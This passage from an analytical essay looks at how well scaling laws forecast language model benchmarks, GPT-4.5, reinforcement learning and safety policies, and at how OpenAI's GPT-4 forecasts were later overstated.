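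Their training records also help explain the abrupt gains on MMLU. Accuracy on the lettered questions began at chance, then rose rapidly at around 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B. Given their batch sizes, the two models started to improve at nearly the same compute, about 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Wei and colleagues had found that models only guessed on MMLU up to a similar level, 10²² FLOP.

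For each model, the rise came at the same time on every benchmark. A model is unlikely to have suddenly learned law, physics and social skills together, so it more likely learned to match its answer to a letter. Small models' scores on the other version of the same questions had been improving all along. In this case the mirage argument seems largely right about knowledge, even though the jump in the lettered score was real and could not be predicted from the ladder.

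### Forecasts from public models

Outsiders who can't afford to train a series of models of increasing size can use models released by others. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) back-tested this approach by fitting S-shaped curves that relate benchmark scores to training compute. The average error in predicting across a tenfold increase in compute was about 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks, and about 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks.

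MMLU is itself an average over its subjects, so a forecaster could predict the total well and still be badly wrong about, say, virology.

Compute predicts performance imperfectly when models come from many developers, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a measure of general ability. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation, with the largest accounting for nearly 80%. Within each family, this largest factor rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

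They then used these factors to predict scores on other tasks. They fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They published the fitted formulas in May 2024, and by September they had tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. Few other preregistered forecasts of benchmark scores could be checked by outsiders.

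The predictions closely matched the larger models' performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. Predictions based on compute were much less accurate. Ruan and colleagues suggest that some gains had looked sudden because earlier plots had only a handful of models spread over many orders of magnitude. With dozens of models, they saw a steep but smooth curve, and could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where it would rise.

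Researchers have also used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents. Their method needs the target model's results on standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, so it can estimate how a finished model will do on a new test. To apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict those benchmark scores from compute.

| Forecast | Target | Extrapolation distance | Error |
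|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecaster | GPT-4 on MMLU | About 6 | 7.5 points too low |
| Meta | Llama 3 405B on ARC Challenge | About 3,800 in the first step, 46 in the second | Slightly too low, no figure given |
| Bhagia and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B and 13B on eight benchmarks | About 80 and 200 | 0.3 to 11.1 points |
| Owen | Public models on BIG-Bench Hard and single BIG-bench tasks | 10 | About 6 points and 18 points |
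| Ruan and colleagues | Newer public models on emergent tasks | Up to about 450, with other benchmark scores as inputs | Mean squared error for each task, no single figure in points |

### How often the fits fail

The researchers behind these results chose which benchmarks to forecast, and some left out those they expected to be difficult to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues, for instance, excluded two as too noisy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined a less selective sample, all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models.

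They checked whether performance on each task followed a simple curve,

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on a general body of text, y is the task score and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly in this way. On the other 28, larger models did worse, scores rose and fell, the results were too noisy to show a pattern, there was no trend at all, or performance stayed flat and then took off.

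The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between models. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on a collection of computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner.

Small differences in experimental setup also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but improved steadily in another group's experiments, which used more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range.

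The 39% figure is a useful warning, but it doesn't mean that 61% of careful forecasts would fail. The study counted a task as irregular if its scores stayed flat and then rose sharply, even though an S-shaped curve can describe that pattern. Whether a forecaster could have predicted the rise depends on how much of it appears in the small models' scores. The study also used general loss, whereas both Meta and Bhagia et al. used the penalty on each benchmark's own answers. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the difficulties, and they limit their conclusion to current practice.

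The reversals between training sets also matter less for a laboratory forecasting its own model, since it can keep the training data the same. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, cites evidence that loss then tracks ability even across different architectures and ways of splitting text into tokens. Part of the objection remains, because most of the 46 tasks were irregular even when the training data and the test text stayed the same.

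Hu, Pan and colleagues, including Lourie and Cho, developed a possible solution in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). They trained a small neural network to forecast scores without assuming any particular curve. The network uses a model's scores from the first 20% of a training run and its probabilities on individual tokens of text to predict the scores for the rest of the run. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss.

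On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points and the S-shaped curves' was 3.6. The curves barely beat always guessing the average MMLU score from the training data, which gave an error of 3.9 points. Most of the models were small, so there was little change in their MMLU scores to predict. The network also needs a fifth of the target's training run, so it extrapolates at most fivefold and can't help a laboratory decide whether to start the run.

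*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the lack of information in small models' scores more directly, by giving the models varying amounts of help with each question. Even models that score near zero without help improve smoothly as the hints get stronger. A forecaster can then fit accuracy as a function of both model scale and hint strength, and use the fit to predict how a large model will do without hints. In the paper's main example, a curve fitted only to the scores without hints overestimated the larger models' scores, while the fit that included hints was accurate. OpenAI could have tried this in 2022 with its existing small models, because it requires only new prompts.

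## Forecasts after GPT-4: GPT-4.5 and reinforcement learning

In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before training future large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It gave safety as the reason.

This would be stricter than OpenAI's approach for GPT-4, when it forecast the loss shortly after the run started and registered the coding predictions sometime before the run ended. The new predictions would also cover more than one coding test. But OpenAI did not promise to publish them, and a company can register a forecast in an internal document and later choose how much of it to share with outsiders.

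### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next major step in pre-training was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 as its largest model at the time. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the training data and methods in general terms and gives no forecast of the loss or of any score. It compares GPT-4.5's safety results with those of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, rather than with predictions.

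OpenAI did run automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training. These tests serve some of the same safety purpose as a forecast because they can reveal a new ability before the model is finished, but they give less warning and can't inform the decision to start the run.

The best evidence that OpenAI made a forecast comes from its chief research officer, Mark Chen. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, an interview published on the day of GPT-4.5's release, Kantrowitz (2025) asked whether returns from scaling were tailing off. Chen replied that OpenAI was seeing "the same returns". He said the company projects performance from all the models it has trained before, and that GPT-4.5 was the point at the next order of magnitude. He did not say what quantity OpenAI had projected, when, or how large the error was.

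A senior OpenAI employee has said that a forecast existed and came true, but he gave no predicted value to compare with the result. That is less than OpenAI published about GPT-4, and far less than Marin published about its runs in 2026. His statement also doesn't show whether OpenAI registered forecasts for its later models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6.

If the projection did use all of OpenAI's earlier models, it was probably easier than the 2023 projection. With GPT-4 in the fit, the extrapolation distance would be only about 10, compared with 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. But the older models had different training recipes, which makes them a less reliable guide.

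Chen also linked the forecast to the model's name. He said OpenAI can predict the gains from an order of magnitude of compute and efficiency improvements, and found that the new model "aligns with what 4.5 would be". This is weak evidence of a successful prediction, since OpenAI could choose the name after seeing the results. Counting efficiency improvements together with compute also makes the forecast harder to check. If OpenAI had estimated the efficiency gain from GPT-4.5's own performance, the model would have matched the forecast automatically.

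### The conversation of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a recorded conversation with some of the people who trained GPT-4.5. According to the extracts in *GPT 4.5*, one of them said GPT models have two defining characteristics: their test loss is predictable, and a lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. The team still preferred to measure test loss on OpenAI's internal code, but the extracts include no predicted or final loss.

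In Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, an automated summary of the conversation, the staff are quoted as saying that some parts of the design scaled differently than they expected, even though planning began about a year before the run and included very large trial runs. They also said the finished model had nuanced abilities that were "not in anyone's bingo card". Even if OpenAI forecast the loss correctly, that forecast did not show which abilities to expect.

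OpenAI also changed the training during the run, and some of the changes helped more than expected. As with Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, such changes could hide an error in the forecast.

### Reports of slowing returns

In late 2024, before GPT-4.5 came out, commentators were writing that scaling had begun to give disappointing results. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?*, which introduces an opinion piece, says much of the field was quietly acknowledging that large unreleased models were less powerful than scaling laws had predicted, but it names no models and gives no figures. Kantrowitz asked Chen about similar reports, including one that OpenAI had to stop and restart the GPT-4.5 run. Chen said OpenAI often stops a run to diagnose it and sometimes intervenes, and that it had done this with GPT-4 too.

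The argument continued after the launch. OpenAI at first stated in the system card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", but deleted the statement within hours, Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-4.5 also scored below o1 and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on most of the card's tests of dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) described enormous costs, a dwindling supply of good data and diminishing returns. The piece *GPT 4.5* went further and called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

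Disappointment with GPT-4.5 as a product doesn't show that the scaling law for loss failed. The law would fail if the model's loss missed the predicted curve, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

A shortage of data was one good reason to expect a worse loss than the curve implied. In the April conversation, OpenAI's staff described GPT-4.5 as the point where data began to limit them more than compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.838 nats for a model with 350 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between size and data, lowers the loss to 1.795. If the developers have no more data and use all the extra compute on a larger model, the loss falls only to 1.812, which is about 60% of the improvement. A curve fitted to small models that had plenty of data would therefore predict too low a loss.

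### How a model can match its forecast and still disappoint

Scaling laws predict diminishing returns. In the invented curve used earlier for GPT-4's loss,

L(C) = 0.25·C^(−0.08) + 1.0

the last tenfold increase in compute before GPT-4 lowers the loss by 0.051 bits per word. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.042 bits, from 1.250 to 1.208. Chen's "same returns" may therefore mean that GPT-4.5 was on the trend, even if the gain was smaller than the one before.

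The increase in compute was also smaller than users were accustomed to. OpenAI's convention was about 100 times more compute for each whole number in the GPT series, but it aimed for only a tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. On the same curve, the hundredfold increase to GPT-4 lowers the loss by 0.111 bits, more than two and a half times as much as the tenfold increase after it.

An OpenAI staff member credited GPT-4.5's common sense and grasp of nuance to a "few extra bits" of test loss. This can't mean bits per word, because GPT-4's entire loss on OpenAI's code was only about 1.2 bits per word. It makes more sense as a total over a longer passage. A gain of 0.042 bits per word adds up to 4.2 bits over 100 words, so the better model gives the whole passage about 18 times the probability. A user reading one answer may still not notice the improvement.

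The improvement is also unevenly spread. A larger model may learn many facts that are rare in its training data, which lowers the average loss but helps only the users who ask about them. GPT-4.5's early results fit this pattern. In the table, PersonQA tests answers to questions about people, SimpleQA tests short factual answers, and Aider's test measures coding. The PersonQA results come from the system card, and the rest come from *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, which collects figures from the launch.

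| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 28% | 78% | 55% (o1) |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 61.8% | 37.1% | 44% (o1) |
| Aider coding test, score | 23.1% | 45% | 60.4% (o3-mini) |

GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o on all three, and it beat o1 on the two tests of factual knowledge. But o3-mini was already available and was better at programming.

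*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argues that such comparisons were the main reason GPT-4.5 felt like a letdown. OpenAI had released several improved versions of GPT-4 and a series of reasoning models since March 2023, so few people compared GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4. That comparison is the one relevant to a scaling law, which describes what happens when compute grows and the rest of the recipe stays the same.

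Price probably added to the disappointment. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, according to Fortune, but OpenAI's testers preferred its answers in only 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. Someone paying that much more might reasonably expect to prefer the new model nearly every time.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned a reward. For mathematics or code, software can check the answers. Developers use this method to train reasoning models such as o1, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

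OpenAI could largely ignore reinforcement learning when it made its GPT-4 forecasts. GPT-4 went through reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers, but OpenAI found that the model's exam performance came mainly from pre-training. On multiple-choice questions, the versions before and after reinforcement learning did equally well on average.

That is no longer a safe assumption. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) credits reinforcement learning with many of the most important abilities of current models. It cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of the compute used for its pre-training. In the worked example for GPT-4's coding forecast, 3.75% more compute would raise the pass rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.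 A formula that treats all compute alike therefore can't capture the effect of reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needed less compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who relied on total training compute alone would have wrongly expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

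### Extending reinforcement-learning runs

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, tried to make reinforcement learning as predictable as pre-training. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* calls theirs the first definitive paper on the subject. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, had the model attempt each of them 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted the average pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

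R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate rises quickly at first and doesn't yet follow the curve.

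They fitted the curve to the first part of a run, extended it, and then continued the run to check the prediction. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their fitted constants, give the share of the total possible gain that the model had made by the end of the fitted part and by the end of the run.

| Run | End of fit (GPU-hours) | End of run (GPU-hours) | Distance | Gain by end of fit | Gain by end of run |
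|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, largest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 93% | 98% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard runs | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2 | 90% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 | 90% | 98% |

In the largest run, a fit to the first half gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. The difference is within the 2-percentage-point margin that Khatri and colleagues estimated by repeating a smaller run three times. They say the later results closely followed the extended curves, but they give no error for the final pass rates.

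These forecasts were accurate, but the change they predicted was fairly small. By 50,000 GPU-hours the largest run had made 93% of its possible gain, and the fitted curve implies that the pass rate would rise by at most about 3 percentage points over the second half. A forecaster who assumed no further progress would also have been nearly right. The Scout forecast was somewhat harder because the pass rate could still rise by up to about 6 points.

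The estimated ceiling still depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same part of the largest run put the ceiling at a 100% pass rate. When Khatri and colleagues left out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's estimate fell to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times. The two formulas are almost the same at high compute, but a power law can't describe the earlier part of the run, where progress speeds up before it slows down. Including that part in the fit distorts the power law's estimate of the ceiling.

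The curves are most useful for choosing between training recipes. For example, letting the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens raised the fitted ceiling from 61.0% to 64.5%. But the model then needed about 11,300 GPU-hours to make half of its gain, compared with 2,500 for shorter answers, so a developer who compared the two recipes early on would have picked the one with the lower ceiling.

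The method works only for stable recipes. The original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many of its answers ran over the length limit, and a version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000. The formula can't predict a collapse because the score it predicts can only rise towards a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that runs tended to become unstable once 10% to 15% of answers were being cut off, which makes the share of cut-off answers a useful warning sign.

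A good forecast for the held-out problems, which came from the same collection as the training problems, may not carry over to other tests either. In runs that used less data for each update to the model, scores on outside benchmarks stagnated while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept improving.

The biggest difference from OpenAI's forecasts is that Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of runs already in progress. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from separate, smaller models, and said it used none of GPT-4's partial results. The S-shaped curve has to be fitted to data from the early part of the run being forecast. The formula also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Forecasting a larger model before training it would require knowing how A, B and C_mid change with model size and pre-training, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work.

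### Scores attainable after post-training

Another approach is to skip the details of post-training and ask how well the best finished models do for a given amount of pre-training compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with results from thousands of open models, many of them different post-trained versions of the same base model. For each benchmark they fitted

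q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log₁₀C)))

where C is the compute used to pre-train the base model, and y₀, L, a and b are fitted constants. They chose the constants so that about 98% of models with a given compute would score below the curve. The result is a boundary near the top of the range, which leaves out a few exceptional scores that might be errors.

The table gives their estimates for 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixteenth of the rough estimate for GPT-4.

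| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 54% |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether these boundaries hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted a boundary to the models from each of the first three periods and compared it with models from the next period. On four benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR), the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

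This is less precise than it sounds. The share can't exceed 100%, so a boundary that was far too high would also pass. A share of 96% means that twice as many models beat the boundary as intended, but it doesn't show by how much they beat it. Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure that accounts for the size of the misses, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error in the share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

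They also compared old and new models only where their ranges of compute overlapped. The test therefore shows whether a boundary still holds for newer models, but not whether anyone could extend it to a much larger model, as OpenAI did with its curves for GPT-4.

Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept exceeding the old boundary. In a separate fit based on model size and release date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. Developers now train small models on more text, which raises their training compute and probably explains some of both increases. But it can hardly explain why mathematics improved so much more.

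Post-training is a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. The models were well below it on mathematics and instruction-following, so post-training had more to add there, and better methods could keep adding more. Mathematics is also well suited to reinforcement learning because software can check the answers.

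Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still held for the best of these models on most benchmarks, but not on MATH Level 5. Scores there improved mainly among models with the most pre-training compute, so a forecaster using the old boundary would have underestimated the strongest models most.

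## How the claim shaped beliefs about scaling

Many AI researchers already believed in scaling when OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts in March 2023, and the forecasts gave them a new example. Some writers then overstated OpenAI's claim, saying that the company had predicted GPT-4's performance as a whole when it had claimed to predict only "some aspects" of it.

### Beliefs before GPT-4

The belief goes back at least to 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws and OpenAI announced GPT-3. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3's loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers therefore had evidence nearly three years before GPT-4 that a loss curve could hold far beyond the models used to fit it.

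In February 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, described large models as a paradoxical mix of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. The group included Kaplan and Henighan.

They compared loss and performance on individual tasks to seasonal averages and daily weather. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that text. If arithmetic problems supply one in every million tokens of the test text, and a larger model learns to solve them, its loss on those tokens might fall from 5 bits per token to zero. Its average loss would then fall by only 0.000005 bits, which is far too little to see on a chart.

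Their examples came from models that already existed. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. A family of Google models that wrote short programs improved very little as their size grew about a hundredfold. When the size then roughly doubled, the share of their programs that solved the given task rose from 6% to 13%.

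They also raised a problem that better curve-fitting can't solve. People can ask a language model about anything, so its developers may not learn of an ability until someone tries it, and they can only register forecasts for abilities they have thought of testing. The makers of the game AI Dungeon, for instance, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could steer it to any topic.

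Ganguli and colleagues had already used the phrase "predictable scaling", which OpenAI later used as the heading for its GPT-4 forecasts. OpenAI's contribution was to forecast performance before it knew the result, across a wider range of compute than the GPT-3 curve had covered, and to predict a practical skill as well as loss.

### Bowman's reading of the forecast

Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, reprinted OpenAI's loss chart in April 2023, within weeks of its publication. He used it to illustrate the first of his eight points about language models, that they "predictably get more capable" as developers invest more in them.

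The chart shows only the loss on one company's code, which is not enough to support the heading. Bowman is more careful in the text, describing the predictable quantities as "coarse-but-useful" and explaining in the next section that scaling laws generally predict only loss on test text. A laboratory that trains a larger model is therefore "buying a mystery box". It can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can't say which ones or how to prepare for them.

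Bowman supported this with results from the 202 tasks in BIG-bench. Overall performance tends to improve with scale, but performance on a single task may rise gradually, jump, stay level, fall or fluctuate. Even the abilities that made GPT-3 famous were unexpected. Researchers seem to have discovered only after training that it could learn a practical task from a few examples, and they found that it could reason step by step only months after its release.

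Bowman wrote that the small models behind the loss forecast "collectively" took about 0.1% of the resources needed for GPT-4, but OpenAI gave a limit for each model and never published a total. The figure probably comes from the abstract of OpenAI's report, which gives a limit of a thousandth of GPT-4's compute for both forecasts.

For the loss forecast, 0.1% is probably too high an estimate of the small models' combined compute as a share of GPT-4's. The largest of them used about 0.01%, so it would take ten models of that size to reach 0.1%. If each model used a tenth as much compute as the next larger one, the total would be about 0.011%. For the coding forecast, 0.1% would be slightly too low if the largest model alone used that much, because the smaller ones would add to the total.

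Neither total includes the work of making the training system predictable. A laboratory without such a system couldn't get a reliable forecast using only a thousandth of the compute needed to train its next model.

Bowman's account spread quickly, but sometimes only in part. On 5 April, Willison (2023), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the passage on how scaling laws allow precise predictions and help attract investment, without Bowman's mystery box comparison.

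### From "some aspects" to "performance"

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2023) helped establish "predictable scaling" as a technical term. The survey describes it as a new mechanism introduced with GPT-4, although the phrase was already at least a year old. The survey is still in use, and its March 2026 version mentions the forecasts several times, more carefully in some places than in others.

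In one passage, Zhao and colleagues correctly report that OpenAI could predict some capabilities, such as coding. They add that a lower loss doesn't always improve performance on a task, citing inverse scaling as an example. Elsewhere they write, without this qualification, that small models can be used to predict the performance of large ones.

Company blogs have simplified the claim further. In *What GPT-4 Technical Report Teaches About Building Safe AI Systems*, an article for the AI company Galileo, Bronsdon credits OpenAI with infrastructure that predicts a model's final performance using a thousandth of the computing resources.

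The table compares these statements with OpenAI's text. It includes the mistake by Hu and colleagues about the compute needed to predict task performance.

| Source | Statement | OpenAI's text |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman | The small models together took about 0.1% of the resources | A limit for each model, and no total |
| Zhao and colleagues | Small models reliably predict the performance of large ones | Some aspects of performance |
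| Zhao and colleagues | The method predicts final performance "during model training" | Separate small models, with no partial results from GPT-4 used for the loss forecast |
| Bronsdon | A thousandth of the resources is enough to predict final performance | Some aspects of performance, with a limit of a thousandth for each model |
| Hu and colleagues | Task performance is predictable with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute | A ten-thousandth for loss, a thousandth for coding |

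"Performance" is easy to misread here because people who train models often use it to mean loss. In that sense the survey is nearly right. A loss forecast is enough for both of the uses Zhao and colleagues give for predictable scaling, which are trying out training methods on small models and noticing early that a large run has gone wrong.

Other readers are more likely to take "performance" to mean exam results. The forecasts in OpenAI's report appear a few pages away from the bar exam results, in which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Someone who had read only that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance could easily assume that it had predicted this jump. OpenAI published no forecast for the bar exam or any other exam in the report.

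OpenAI's launch page may have contributed to the confusion. Near the top, it describes GPT-4 as the company's first large model whose "training performance" it could predict accurately, but it doesn't explain what the company had predicted until much further down.

### The case for investment

The argument that scaling laws make large models a safer investment is older than the GPT-4 forecasts. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the laws "de-risk investments" because a developer can calculate the resources needed to reach a given loss and compare their cost with the expected benefit. They thought many institutions had already started building large models for this reason.

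They also tried to connect scale with commercial value. In a small experiment, they used language models as recommendation systems, with almost no examples of the task, and larger models performed better. This was a first step towards estimating what a model might earn, but it did not estimate earnings for models that had not yet been trained.

Bowman repeated the investment argument in 2023 with GPT-4 as the new example, writing that scaling laws let a team propose a project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result will be economically valuable. This claim goes further than the forecasts, because OpenAI predicted loss and not revenue. The loss forecast could reassure an investor that a large run would not fail for technical reasons, but it did not cover what customers would pay.

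Bowman also noted that GPT-4's development had helped prompt a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Microsoft announced that investment in January 2023, two months before the public learned of the forecasts. Microsoft may have seen the forecasts privately, or may have relied on trying the model, which had finished training the previous summer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a more general case for spending. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale". In *Three Observations* (2025), he described a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and wrote that more spending appears to bring continuous and predictable gains. Neither essay mentions the GPT-4 forecasts. Under a logarithmic relationship, each equal step in intelligence takes a fixed multiple of the resources needed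 for the last, so predictable gains need not be profitable.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, puts the computing cost of the largest current training runs at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It also lists plans by Meta to spend $65 billion on computing infrastructure and by OpenAI to spend $500 billion. Much of that money will pay for research and for running models, and forecasts of pre-training loss give little help in deciding how much to spend on either.

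It is hard to say how much the GPT-4 forecasts influenced beliefs about scaling. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor date the change in opinion to GPT-4's release, after which the dominant view in the technology industry was that continued scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Anyone who used GPT-4 could see its abilities, which probably persuaded far more people than two charts in a technical report.

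### Forecasts in safety policy

OpenAI presented its forecasts as work on safety as well as engineering. On the GPT-4 launch page, it called the ability to predict and prepare for future capabilities "critical for safety" and wrote that this work got far too little attention relative to its potential impact. It hoped to give society better guidance about what to expect from future systems.

Some precautions, such as securing a model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, take months to put in place. A company that waits to start until tests reveal a dangerous ability may already need them.

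OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, turned this reasoning into rules. It graded risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, from low to critical. Some precautions applied when a model reached a given risk level or when OpenAI forecast that it would. For example, a forecast of "high" risk required stronger security by the time the model reached that level. OpenAI also promised to keep researching how dangerous capabilities change with scale.

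In a hypothetical case in the framework, OpenAI's staff discover a better way of prompting models. They project that the cybersecurity risk will become critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI then halts work on the model until safeguards are in place.

This assumes that a company can forecast a specific dangerous ability months ahead, which is much harder than what OpenAI did for GPT-4. The coding forecast relied on small models solving each problem at least some of the time. One of the framework's examples of critical cybersecurity risk is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in all kinds of software without human help. A small model would probably fail at that every time, so there would be no pass rates to extrapolate. OpenAI had left the 15 hardest HumanEval problems out of its forecast for much the same reason.

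Besides forecasts, the framework called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) had more than doubled. A thousandfold increase in compute is about ten doublings, so under this rule OpenAI would have tested models about ten times between the largest one in its coding forecast and GPT-4. An unexpected ability would have been much less likely to develop unnoticed.

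Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 was built on a similar idea and called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. The policy assumes that abilities won't change too dangerously between tests, which is much weaker than assuming that anyone can predict them across a 1,000-fold increase. That assumption could still fail if an ability jumped within a single fourfold increase, as three-digit addition nearly did in GPT-3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* assessed both companies' policies and considered them net-positive.

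The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved further towards testing. It ties most tests to a model's deployment instead of to increases in compute. One reason it gives for the update is that advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities with less training than before, which makes compute a poorer warning sign. It also treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

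The 2025 version still uses forecasts. OpenAI can test an unfinished model if it forecasts a severe risk during development, and it requires extra safeguards for models it expects to reach the critical level. But the framework gives no method for making these forecasts and no standard for their accuracy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written with American and European law in mind, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally.

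Governments have generally been careful to distinguish loss from abilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, which informed the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, has a heading that says performance improves predictably with more compute and data, but the text below it applies this only to predicting the next word. The paper describes average scores across many tasks as fairly predictable, but concludes that nobody can reliably predict which specific new capabilities a larger model will gain.

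The paper's chart of falling loss comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, so the paper could make the general case for scaling without OpenAI's chart. The UK government published the paper with a note that it does not represent government policy. It summarized what experts thought at the time, and its position is close to the one Ganguli and colleagues had taken the year before.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes much the same view. It says developers could keep increasing compute, data and efficiency until about 2030, with the largest models using up to 125 times more compute. It expects abilities to advance substantially if these trends continue, but concludes that researchers can't reliably predict when a specific capability will appear and disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are. The report presents four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration,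 rather than a single forecast.

A government that waits for a dangerous ability to appear may have too little time to respond, but if it acts on every possible scenario, it will spend money on dangers that never arise. A reliable capability forecast would help a great deal, which is a good reason to take OpenAI's aim seriously even though its 2023 results were narrow.

### The sceptics

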